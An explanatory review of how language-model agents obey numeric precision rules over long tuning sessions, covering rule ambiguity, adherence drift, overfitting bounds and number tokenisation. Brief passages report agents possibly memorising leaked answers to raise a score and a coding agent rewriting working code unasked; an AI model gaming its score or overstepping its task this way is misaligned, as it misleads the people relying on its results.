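# How language models keep to a stated precision when they optimise, and how they follow instructions over long sessions

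## What a precision rule is and what counts as breaking it

A precision rule limits how finely someone may set or change a number. Examples are "round the price to the nearest ten" and "change only the first significant digit", which is the first digit that is not zero, such as the 3 in 0.0375. People now let language models tune numbers by trial and error, in sessions that can run to thousands of tries. Anyone who adds a precision rule to such a request needs to know whether the model will obey it through to the end. No published experiment appears to have tested the first-significant-digit rule itself, so the evidence comes from other numeric limits and from standing instructions that have nothing to do with numbers.

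For example, a model might tune ten constants in a script that trains a smaller model. One constant is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. The user asks for the lowest possible error on held-out data, allows a hundred tries, and adds the first-significant-digit rule, perhaps so that the constants don't fit chance patterns in that data.

The language model works here as an agent that acts through tools, such as editing files and running programs, over many steps. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the optimisation loop that such agents follow in machine learning research. The agent modifies a training script, trains a model, requests that model's score on validation data, and uses the score to decide what to try next. It keeps an edit only if the score improves. A round is one pass through this loop or, in chat experiments,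 one exchange. Fortune (2026) reported on a well-known version by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which has a single file for the agent to modify, a single metric, a fixed time limit for each experiment, and a plain text file of instructions on what the agent must not change and when to stop.

The score is the objective, and the digit rule is a constraint that every edit must satisfy, whatever its effect on the score. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark that adds behavioural instructions to tool-use tasks, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the result but broke an instruction. Those instructions covered things like formatting and when to ask for clarification, so the figure is not an estimate for digit rules.

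An agent also needs software around the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It builds the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks, and it includes the instruction files. A model can process only a limited amount of text at one time, its context window, and a hundred rounds of edits and logs may exceed that limit. To let the work continue, the harness then replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, a step called compaction. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Their harness kept the benchmark's rules in one file and a running log in another, so that a fresh agent could pick up the work after compaction.

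Whether the rule keeps its exact wording after compaction therefore depends on where it was written. If it is in a rules file that the harness loads again, it comes back word for word. If the person only typed it in round 1, only the summary's version remains, and that might be "keep the constants round" instead of the stated precision.

### Two readings of the rule

Prime Intellect's agents had no precision rule to follow. The best configuration from one of them, Claude Code, used a learning rate of 0.0375, a weight decay of 0.025 and a value of 0.3825 for another constant. Suppose the digit rule applied to that learning rate.

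Under the value reading, a constant may have only one significant digit, so 0.04 passes and 0.0375 fails. Under the edit reading, the leading digit may change but the others must stay the same, so changing 0.0375 to 0.0475 passes, and changing it to 0.04 fails because the 7 and the 5 are gone.

Any positive constant can be written as d × 10ᵏ + r, where d is the leading digit, k gives its place, and r is the remainder. For example, 0.0375 is 3 × 10⁻² + 0.0075. Under the value reading, the new number must have r = 0, but d and k can change freely. Under the edit reading, only d can change, and k and r keep their old values. No edit to 0.0375 can satisfy both, because the value reading requires removing the 0.0075 and the edit reading requires keeping it. For a constant with only one nonzero digit, such as 0.03, the edit reading is simply stricter. It allows the other eight multiples of 0.01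 from 0.01 to 0.09, while the value reading also allows numbers such as 0.3 or 0.0005.

Real edits divide the same way. The website Garry's List reproduces the annotated results of a run of Karpathy's loop, in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 improvements. The last four rows below come from those results. The agent was under no digit rule during that run.

| Edit | Value reading | Edit reading |
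|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 → 0.0475 | fails | passes |
| 0.0375 → 0.04 | passes | fails |
| 0.0375 → 0.0412 | fails | fails |
| learning rate 0.004 → 0.008 | passes | passes |
| base frequency 10000 → 50000 | passes | passes |
| initial value 0.1 → 0.05 | passes | fails |
| batch size 524K → 262K | fails | fails |

The row for 0.1 → 0.05 is the one most likely to surprise readers. The edit only halves a one-digit number, but the edit reading forbids it because the leading digit moves one place to the right. It also forbids going from 0.09 to 0.1, where the leading digit moves one place to the left. Batch sizes are awkward because engineers like to set them to powers of two, and only 1, 2, 4 and 8 have one significant digit. Some cases aren't covered by either reading until someone adds a convention. Zero has no first significant digit, so adding a 5% warm-up where there was none (another edit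 on the list) leaves no original digit to compare with. And 50000 has one significant digit only if trailing zeros do not count.

The words "change only" suggest the edit reading. But a person who dislikes the look of 0.3825 probably wants the value reading, and may not notice that they asked for something else.

### When an unclear rule looks like disobedience

Suppose the person intends the value reading but the agent adopts the edit reading. The agent moves the learning rate from 0.0375 to 0.0475, then to 0.0575. A checker is a program that determines from the edit alone whether the agent obeyed, and one written for the value reading will fail every one of these edits. The adherence rate, here the share of rounds in which the agent obeyed the constraint, will be zero even though the agent followed a defensible version of the rule in every round.

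Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found the same problem in a customer-service benchmark that scores agents against one approved course of action per task. Cao identified 17 places in its airline and retail rules where the text allowed more than one reading. One airline clause offers compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling". The agents treated the change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld the compensation. The benchmark's annotator had read the clause more leniently, and on one task none of 12 runs succeeded. On another task with an unclear rule, 9 of 12 runs succeeded because the agents' reading happened to match the annotator's more often. Only seven tasks were affected, too few to rely on the averages, and the three models tested (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) have since been replaced, but the task with no successes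 in 12 runs is still hard to dismiss.

The retail rules had an ambiguity more like the one in a digit rule. Agents could call certain tools only "once per order", but it was unclear whether a failed attempt counted. This didn't affect the scores, because the software rejected further changes once an order had been modified. A harness that rejects forbidden edits would resolve the ambiguity in the digit rule the same way, provided its author had chosen an interpretation.

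A precision rule may also leave unclear whether the agent must round numbers that were already in the file, such as 0.3825. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested a similar conflict, in which a project's instruction file called for one convention and its existing code followed another. Without guidance, Claude Code's choices matched the existing code 7.5% of the time, and those of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, matched it 0.8% of the time. Adding one sentence of guidance raised these shares to 94.4% and 88.3%. In 20 of 80 runs without that sentence, Codex CLI also rewrote working code to fit the instruction file. The study tested coding conventions rather than numerical precision, but an agent that applied a precision rule to existing values in the same way would round all ten constants in round 1, and the score would shift because of the rounding rather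 than the tuning.

Some test designers guard against this. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a failed check counts against the model only if a model judge, a language model that scores another model's obedience, rates the visible instruction as clearly requiring what the check tested for. But judges differ in strictness. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had two of them score the same research proposals from 0 to 4 for adherence to fixed constraints, and one scored about half a point lower than the other. Much of the disagreement was over whether a proposal had kept a constraint or stretched it, a question that does not arise for a digit rule with a settled meaning.

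### Steady errors, drift and old violations

Even when the rule's meaning is settled, an agent may sometimes break it. A poor record over a hundred rounds can come from a small, constant chance of error in each round, a chance that grows as the session goes on, or one old violation that stays in the file and that a checker finds again every round. These causes need different remedies, but the usual summary figures don't distinguish between them.

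If the agent obeys with the same probability p in each round, and rounds are independent, the chance of N clean rounds is pᴺ. At 99% per round, the chance of a clean run of 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% it is about 90%. The same agent can therefore have "99% adherence" counted by round and "37% adherence" counted by whole run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps at which the chance of a clean run drops to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). That chance drops to 50% after about 69 rounds at 99% per round, and after about 693 at 99.9%. The 99% may itself come from a lower error rate per constant. An agent that edits all ten constants each round, with a one in a thousand chance of mishandling each, obeys in about 99% of rounds.

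Wang and colleagues treat pᴺ only as a baseline, because one error can make the next more or less likely and because agents sometimes recover. Recovery matters less here, since a later repair does not make the run clean. Their general form replaces the fixed chance with a separate one for each round. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), where hₜ is the chance that the first violation comes in round t, given none before. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) likewise proposes a constant failure rate as a baseline for measuring departures.

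Instruction drift is one such departure, in which the adherence rate falls as the session goes on while the instruction stays the same. It may not show in the final result at all. If the chance of a violation rises evenly from almost nothing in round 1 to almost 2% in round 100, the chance of a clean run is about 37%, the same as with a steady 1% chance per round. But at round 50, 78% of the drifting agent's runs are still clean, compared with 61% of the steady agent's.

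Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a broader version of this for curves that plot success against task length. A curve of the usual shapes, however well measured, cannot rule out an error rate that rises within the task. Part of the reason is that tasks differ. If half the sessions never break the rule and half break it in 2% of rounds, the pooled chance of a first violation falls over time because the error-prone sessions leave the count early. Checkpoints inside a run help show whether the error rate rises, and so does running the same task at two lengths. Zhao compared two lengths of a chained arithmetic task on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when there were only 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A follow-up experiment traced most of the gap to the longer lists of numbers in the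 prompt, so a longer task can hurt the early steps as well as the late ones.

A good fit to the compounding formula does not settle whether a model drifts either. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on multi-step tasks. Success fell with length roughly as pᴺ predicts in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. This drop could be drift, but earlier errors carried forward could also explain part of it, since agents that had gone wrong rarely recovered.

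Violations of a precision rule tend to persist because the optimisation loop keeps edits that improve the score. Suppose the agent changes 0.03 to 0.0375 in round 12 of 100, which breaks the rule under the value reading, and the score improves, so the loop keeps the edit. In the remaining 88 rounds, the agent follows the rule and doesn't touch that constant. A checker that inspects the whole file after every round reports 89 failures and 11% adherence, while one that inspects only what changed reports one failure and 99% adherence.

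Over many sessions, the whole-file count will rise with the number of rounds, which looks like drift even though the agent has not become less careful. If each round has a steady 1% chance of a violation and no violations are repaired, the share of files containing a violation is about 10% after 10 rounds, 39% after 50 and 63% after 100.

Measuring the rate of new violations in each round, against the file as it stood just before the edit, therefore separates the three. The rate stays flat if the chance of error is steady and rises if there is drift. An old violation counts only in the round that introduced it, however long it stays in the file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) applied the same principle to a coding convention. Agents had to open every new or modified function with a fixed comment, and the scoring ignored functions they had not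 touched. Sinha and colleagues did the same for arithmetic. Their models kept a running sum, and a step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

The count of violations has to include discarded edits, since they can break the rule too. In Karpathy's run, only 15 of the 83 experiments were kept as improvements, so most experiments would otherwise be left out. The count should also account for how many constants the agent changes. An agent that changes one constant per round early on and five per round later will break the rule more often per round, even if it is no more likely to break it on any one constant.

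Detecting a trend also takes many sessions, because at an average of one violation per hundred rounds, a single session provides almost no evidence about a trend. Over a hundred sessions of a hundred rounds each, the drifting agent described above would produce about 25 violations in the first fifty rounds and 75 in the last fifty, while the steady one would produce about 50 in each half.

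## Why limit precision: the argument from description length

A validation set is a sample, so a model's score on it is partly luck. An edit with no real effect can still beat the previous version about half the time, and an optimisation loop that keeps every improvement will keep it. After many rounds, some of the edits in the file have made the model better and others only fit the sample, and nobody can tell which from the score. A precision rule reduces the number of settings the loop can end on, so fewer of them could fit the sample by chance.

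Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much luck can inflate the score of the version a loop selects. They let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, kept whichever version scored best, and checked the results on 600 items that the loop never used. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the loop selected on 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of rewrites (depending on the setting) improved on the version they were meant to replace, so the loop relied on a noisy score to reject the rest. These loops edited text, but selection works the same way with numbers.

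The agent also sees each score before it chooses the next edit, which can make the error from luck grow faster. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, compare two cases. If someone writes down t models in advance and scores them all on n examples, the largest error from luck grows like √(log t / n). If each choice depends on the earlier scores, the error can grow like √(t / n), and after about n tries the score may mean nothing. Heavily reused benchmarks have held up much better than this worst case, and description length is one explanation.

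### Counting the possible results

The idea is to count the results the agent could end on instead of the tries it makes. Suppose the final settings must come from a list M that someone fixed before looking at the validation data. For any single model on the list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average loss on n examples differs from its true loss by more than ε. That chance is at most 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens for at least one model on the list is then at most |M| times as large, where |M| is the number of entries. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε gives the theorem that Bertran and colleagues use. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

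gap ≤ √( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

The formula does not depend on the number of rounds, so the agent may try any number of settings, in any order and in response to any scores, as long as its final choice is an entry on the list. The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that the examples are independent draws, and that each entry determines its model without further use of the validation data. The description length is log₂|M|, the number of bits needed to pick out one entry.

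Arora and Zhang had already applied this reasoning to well-known image classifiers. They counted the bits needed to tell a referee how to reproduce a model, assuming the referee knows everything discovered before the test set existed and nothing discovered since. A constant such as 0.01 took 8 bits. The full description of ResNet-152, a large network, took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English words and what they let the referee know. With 50,000 test images, these lengths gave upper bounds of 7.4% to 9.5% on its true error rate, compared with a measured rate of 4.5%.

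The same theorem can be applied to a digit rule, although neither paper does so. The calculation below assumes ten constants, 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, with everything else in the training script fixed.

| Rule for each constant | Possible values | Bits per constant | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit reading: only the leading digit changes | 9 | 3.2 | 0.051 |
| Value reading: one digit, six powers of ten | 54 | 5.8 | 0.066 |
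| Two digits, six powers of ten | 540 | 9.1 | 0.082 |
| Three digits, six powers of ten | 5,400 | 12.4 | 0.095 |
| No rule: any 32-bit number | about 4.3 billion | 32 | 0.150 |

A bound of 0.066 means that if the tuned model gets 10% of the validation examples wrong, its true error rate is at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence. A single model chosen in advance would have a bound of 0.019. Going from three digits to one helps only about as much as doubling the validation set, since three digits per constant would also give 0.066 with about 10,300 examples. Every bound in the table is larger than the gain from a typical late edit, so none can show that a particular edit lowered the true error rate.

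The calculation also shows roughly how strictly the agent has to obey. If one of the ten constants may have three digits while the other nine keep to one, the bound rises from 0.066 to 0.071. One slip therefore weakens the bound only slightly, provided that someone set the limit on slips in advance.

The bigger problem is that agents rarely change only constants. If the agent can rewrite the training code, add an eleventh constant or pick the random seed that scores best, the list of possible results is much longer than the one the table is based on. The argument may also fail for language models because they usually train on a loss with no upper limit, unlike an error rate, which lies between 0 and 1, and because neighbouring words in a text are not independent examples.

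The edit reading has another weakness, despite its lower bound. If the 75 in 0.0375 came from earlier tuning on the same validation data, the digits this reading keeps already carry information about that data, and the list was not fixed in advance. The value reading removes those digits. Someone who wants a digit rule to protect against overfitting should therefore ask for the value reading, or start from constants that nobody has tuned on that data.

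### Short prompts and one-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues tested whether the strategies that agents find can be described briefly. An explorer agent running on Claude Opus tuned models on eight datasets, from census tables and images to language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds. At each new best score, a second agent condensed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent then trained a model from that prompt and the training data alone, without the validation data or the explorer's code.

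With each prompt length, the third agent came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. All the failures were on two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the prompt left out important details. With an empty prompt, the third agent did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts did contain useful information. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 non-default choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8, when the batch size and two features of the model's design were lost.

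The paper prints three of the prompts in full, and every learning rate and weight decay in them has one significant digit, such as 0.1 or 0.0005, although nobody had asked for round numbers. Three examples cannot show how common this is, and the agent in Prime Intellect's much longer search ended on 0.0375 and 0.3825. But the three prompts suggest that an agent can get good results without tuning learning rates to a second significant digit.

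In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, which is one bit per try. On held-out data, it matched or slightly exceeded the explorer with full scores on all eight datasets. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect without exact scores. They had fixed a limit of 50 tries and seven improvements in advance, so they could apply the theorem to the possible sequences of answers. The resulting 95% confidence intervals on the five classification datasets ranged from ±0.6 to ±2.5 percentage points. The actual gaps between validation and held-out results were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

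They then tried to make the method fail. They told explorers to maximise the validation score by any means, gave them the validation examples and labels, and for several datasets shrank the validation set (to 200 images in one case) or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The third agent, now with 128-token prompts, failed to reproduce the explorer's score at every one of these 38 checkpoints. It also failed at 6 of the other 64, so as a test for overfitting the method had 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

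This is good evidence that overfitting of that kind does not fit into a short prompt. It is weaker evidence for a digit rule, because the explorers overfitted by training on the validation examples, and an agent can do that with every constant at one significant digit. Under ordinary conditions, the explorers showed no overfitting on any of the eight datasets, even with no limit on digits. The formal guarantee for the prompts is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the theorem's bound for a 32-token prompt is about 0.20, and it covers the third agent's model rather than the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues call this bound loose and treat the token limit as a rough measure of description length.

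### How often tuning does harm

Those validation sets were fairly large, with at least 5,000 examples. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked at a wider range of cases, in which an ordinary search program picks the constants. They define overtuning as ending on a configuration that does worse on test data than one the search had previously held as its best. If the search starts at a test error of 20%, reaches 15% and ends at 17%, it has lost 2 of the 5 points it had gained, so the relative overtuning is 0.4. A value above 1 means the search ended on a configuration worse than its first.

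They reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs. In more than a third of the runs, tuning barely improved the test result. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning and about 10% ended worse than they began (a value above 1). The collections differed a great deal. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed it and over 15% ended worse than they began.

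In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs, having 5,000 observations instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning almost in half. Replacing a single validation split with repeated cross-validation, which averages over many splits, cut them by a little over a third. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. The type of model mattered most. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Schneider and colleagues did not compare coarse values with fine ones, so their figures don't show how much of the harm a digit rule would prevent. Still, someone with 500 validation examples has much more reason to want such a rule than someone with 50,000.

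Some of what looked like overfitting in language model agents came from how they were evaluated. Earlier research agents had done worse on test data the longer they ran. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on 30 data science competitions by letting agents choose their own validation splits and report their own scores. Between 24 and 72 hours, the agents' average percentile rank against human competitors went from 56.8 to 56.3. When the researchers fixed the split, hid the labels and did the scoring themselves, the average rose over the same period from 71.8 to 76.0.

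Choosing the final model on separate data made almost no difference, though it should have helped if the agents had been fitting chance patterns in the search data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky data splits and faulty scoring code had misled the earlier agents, though they do not rule out true overfitting as agents get more computing power. A rule limiting digits would have fixed neither problem, so it makes sense to fix the scoring first.

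### What coarse values cost

A coarse rule also excludes good values. If the best learning rate is 0.0145, then under the value reading the agent has to use 0.01 or 0.02. Ordinary rounding gives 0.01, but with learning rates the ratio matters more than the difference, and 0.0145 is 1.45 times 0.01, while 0.02 is only 1.38 times 0.0145. So 0.02 may well be the better choice, and an agent in a loop can try both.

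How much rounding raises the loss depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 models in each of three settings and found that the loss near the optimum is roughly quadratic in the constants, with random noise on top. Small rounding errors therefore raise the loss very little, but the increase grows roughly with the square of the error.

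*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for a small language model, on a grid with steps of 0.002, was 0.016. Raising it to 0.020, the nearest value with one significant digit, increased the loss by 0.023 nats (the unit for a loss computed with natural logarithms). Two changes to the model's attention layers had together reduced the loss by the same amount, so rounding this one constant could cancel out a worthwhile improvement to the design.

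If the loss rises with the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the learning rate and its best value, that one measurement gives a rough curve. On this curve, a model whose best learning rate is 0.0145 would have a loss about 0.048 nats higher at 0.02 and 0.064 nats higher at 0.01. These are estimates from two points, and the true curve may be steeper on the high side, because learning rates of 0.02 disrupted training in some of the study's other runs. With a different optimiser, the increase may be far smaller. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026), which includes runs with the common optimiser Adam, the loss changed little even when the learning rate changed severalfold.

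One-digit values are also unevenly spaced. The step from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the number, while the step from 0.009 to 0.01 adds only 11%. On the same rough curve, the worst-case loss is about 0.055 nats between 0.01 and 0.02, but about 0.001 between 0.009 and 0.01. A two-digit rule would reduce the worst-case loss to about 0.001 nats everywhere, and in the table above it raises the bound only from 0.066 to 0.082. For most people who care about the score, two digits are probably the better choice.

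A setting's third significant digit is rarely worth specifying. Lourie and colleagues retrained an image classifier 128 times with each of several fixed settings. For all but the worst settings, the random seed alone made the error rate vary with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. An agent that compares 0.0375 with 0.0382 after one run each is mostly measuring the effect of the seed. Researchers often start with coarse values anyway. In the study with the 0.023-nat penalty, the team chose the learning rates for its main comparison of training methods from 0.002, 0.004, 0.008, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04.

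The edit reading has a different drawback, because it limits how far a constant can move. Starting from 0.0375, the agent can lower the constant only to 0.0175. If the best value is 0.004, the agent will never reach it, however many rounds it has.

### Thresholds, fresh data and less feedback

A rule that limits digits uses up no data, and a program can check it. But it only guards against overfitting that comes from setting numbers too precisely, while other safeguards work no matter what the agent edits.

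One remedy is to keep an edit only if its improvement is too large to be likely by chance, as some training competitions require. This did badly in Hu and Tang's loops. A standard significance test gave up 7.4 points of real improvement in one setting and 12.3 in another, compared with a simple loop that kept any edit that scored better. With a small selection set, many real improvements are too small to pass the test. The test's error rate also stops being valid when the loop picks the best of several candidates and reuses the same examples every round. Choosing a candidate on half the data and confirming it on the other half did no better than the simple loop.

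A fresh test set is more dependable. It shows how much of the final gain is real, although it doesn't stop the loop from keeping lucky edits. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 unused items, which removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large for judging small gains. They estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

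The agent must not have access to the fresh data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the failure report printed the expected answers. One agent's score kept improving after the other's levelled off, and the score alone could not show whether that agent had found a better algorithm or memorised more of the answers. For the second study, the researchers removed the answers from the report, set aside 107 recordings and did the final scoring themselves.

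Setting data aside leaves less for the search, which is a problem when data is scarce. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which using a separate set to choose the final configuration made results worse for this reason. Repeated cross-validation avoids the problem but requires many more training runs.

One-bit feedback may be the closest substitute for a digit rule. Under the theorem, the bound on 5,000 examples is about 0.067 for a loop of 100 rounds with at most 15 improvements, if both limits are fixed in advance. This is almost the same as the bound for ten constants with one significant digit each, and it still holds if the agent rewrites the code, adds constants or uses any number of digits. One-bit feedback requires the harness to hide the validation score everywhere, including in the training logs, so the agent no longer learns how large each improvement was.

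## Single-round tests: handling digits and obeying numeric limits

It helps to know whether a model can follow a digit rule once before testing whether it keeps to the rule for a hundred rounds. Suppose a user asks a model to change only the first significant digit of 0.0375, and it returns 0.0385. The model may have been unable to identify the 3 as the first significant digit (inability), or it may have identified it and changed the 7 anyway (non-compliance). These failures need different remedies, because software that handles the digits fixes inability but not non-compliance.

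In the published tests closest to this rule, models must pick out or round digits. Others set a different kind of numeric limit, such as a budget that a list of numbers must not exceed, or a limit on text, such as a maximum number of words.

### How a model receives a number

Before a language model processes 0.0375, software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its entry number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model does not receive 0.0375 as a quantity. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of cutting up numbers. GPT-2's tokeniser cut them irregularly, while Llama 2's made every digit a separate token. The tokenisers of GPT-4 and Llama 3 take three digits at a time from the left and put any remainder in a shorter token.

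The three-digit scheme splits the decimals of 0.0375 into 037 and 5, so the leading digit, 3, is in the middle of a token. In 0.375 it comes first in its token, and in 0.00375 it comes last, in 003. The vocabulary entry numbers of 037 and 047 don't show that these tokens differ by one digit, so the model has to learn that in training. To make the edit, it must pick the token that differs in the right place and copy everything else.

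*Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more regular encoding for numbers with four decimals. Every number takes two tokens. The first holds the sign, the two digits before the decimal point and the first decimal, and the second holds the other three decimals. So 99.9999 becomes +999 and 999, and −1.2345 becomes −012 and 345. The table shows some of the constants discussed earlier in both encodings.

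| Number | Decimals in three-digit tokens | Two-token encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 037, 5 | +000, 375 |
| 0.0475 | 047, 5 | +000, 475 |
| 0.04 | 04 | +000, 400 |
| 0.3825 | 382, 5 | +003, 825 |
| 0.4825 | 482, 5 | +004, 825 |
| 0.1 | 1 | +001, 000 |
| 0.05 | 05 | +000, 500 |

In the two-token encoding, the hundredths digit always comes first in the second token. Changing only the leading digit changes only one token. Going from 0.1 to 0.05, which the edit reading forbids, changes both. But the encoding limits decimal places, whereas a digit rule limits significant digits. A learning rate of 0.00005 has one significant digit, but the encoding's four decimal places cannot express it.

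Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write out solutions to problems with two competing goals. Each answer was a list of 20 solutions, and each solution had at least ten numbers that had to stay within given limits. Training on ordinary decimals collapsed, and the model never produced a readable answer. With the two-token encoding alone, 43% to 52% of its solutions met the limits on three of the five problem families, and none did on the other two.

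The full method reached 97% to 99% on all five. It gave each new token an initial representation built from those of ordinary digits and trained the model to come close to the right value. Standard training penalises all wrong tokens equally, however close they are to the right value. These results come from a small model learning to write hundreds of numbers at once, and a large model is much less likely to write a single constant incorrectly.

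Yang and colleagues tested the effect of tokenisation more directly by training small models from scratch on addition and multiplication. One-digit tokens gave the best accuracy and three-digit tokens did poorly, and the gap was larger on numbers longer than those in training. Switching a trained model to a different tokeniser made it worse, so anyone using an existing model has to accept the tokeniser it came with.

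### Picking out and rounding digits

Two of the tasks in Yang and colleagues' *Number Cookbook* come close to what a digit rule requires. In one, the model has to give the digit at a given position in a number. In the other, it has to write a number in scientific notation with a set number of significant digits, so that 65.669 with two digits becomes 6.6e1. The models had to answer without written reasoning or tools. On numbers of 61 to 100 digits, GPT-4o found the right digit only 20% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. It did well on numbers of up to ten digits, and nearly all constants in a training script are that short. *Number Cookbook* also describes GPT-4o's rounding to significant digits as unsatisfactory.

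Newer models still made mistakes on these tasks. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on the benchmark.

| Model | Exact answers, shorter numbers | Exact answers, longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

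These averages cover 44 combinations of task and number format, including hard ones such as arithmetic on fractions, so they don't measure how often a model misreads a leading digit. Reasoning helped mainly with long numbers. With high reasoning, Gemini 3 used 21 times as many tokens per question and did slightly worse on the shorter numbers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that earlier frontier models also needed very long reasoning to solve hard operations such as division and standard deviation.

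A model may also choose a precision that nobody asked for. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a set of materials science problems, includes one that asks for the maximum load on a metal rod. GPT-4o typically answered 57,915 newtons. OpenAI's o1 worked with three or more significant digits but rounded its answer to 58 kilonewtons, and the graders, who expected three digits, marked it wrong. GPT-5 behaved similarly. The question did not state a precision, so the models broke no instruction. Since o1 dropped a digit it already had, a final answer with the wrong number of digits is not good evidence that a model can't work at the right precision.

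### Models as numerical optimisers

In *Exploring the True Potential*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini to search for the minimum of a function, the squared distance from a point that they had shifted by up to 0.1 in each of two directions. They gave the models the best solutions so far, varying the number of decimals shown, and the models proposed new ones.

The models did not reliably do better with more decimals, and sometimes did worse, although more decimals should help here. A model restricted to one decimal can miss the point by up to 0.05 in each direction, which worsens the score by up to 0.005. With two decimals, the unavoidable loss is at most 0.00005. Huang and colleagues recommend using fewer decimals, which also saves tokens. The experiment measured how precision affects the score. It did not test whether models obey a limit on decimals, because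 the prompt's format set the number. All three models are now obsolete, and each setting had only five runs.

Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, separated good solutions from valid ones. They gave o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview three kinds of problem:

- dividing a fixed power budget among radio channels to get the highest total data rate
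- dividing it to get the most data per unit of power
- finding the point nearest to a target that satisfies an exact equation and several inequalities

The models answered with a list of numbers, without a solver or code. A list counted as valid if it had the right length and format and met the constraints within a small tolerance. The test used 30 random problems of each size.

On the first problem, about half of o4-mini's single attempts were valid with 90 channels. More than half of Gemini's were valid up to 170 channels, but from 190 channels on none of its answers was optimal. With fewer channels, many invalid answers slightly exceeded the budget. In one case with 150 channels and a budget of 60, o4-mini's list added up to 60.4482. The non-zero values that Guo and Bereyhi print from this list are all about 0.0045 too high, so o4-mini had found the right pattern but set the overall level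 slightly too high.

Gemini's list for a problem of the same size added up to 60.0105. The values printed from it are correct to four decimals, and rounding 150 numbers to four decimals can change their total by at most 0.0075. So if Gemini used four decimals throughout, at least one of the values that weren't printed must have been wrong.

On larger problems, the most common error was returning a list of the wrong length, which o4-mini did often with 100 or more channels. Giving the models feedback and up to five attempts helped a great deal. For example, Gemini's share of valid answers at 200 channels rose above 90%.

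Only Gemini attempted the third problem, with up to five tries. When the equation had to hold to within 0.001, 93.3% of its answers were valid with 30 variables and 13.3% with 60. The share of valid answers depended heavily on this tolerance and rose when it was loosened. Most of the valid answers were also optimal. The 13.3% pass rate therefore understates how well Gemini handled the rest of the problem, because its arithmetic was not exact enough for the tighter tolerance.

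Xu and colleagues saw the same weakness when they gave their two-goal problems directly to larger models. 62% to 71% of GPT-5.2 Instant's solutions met the limits, depending on the problem family, compared with 79% to 92% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. GPT-5.2 Thinking took nearly two minutes per problem.

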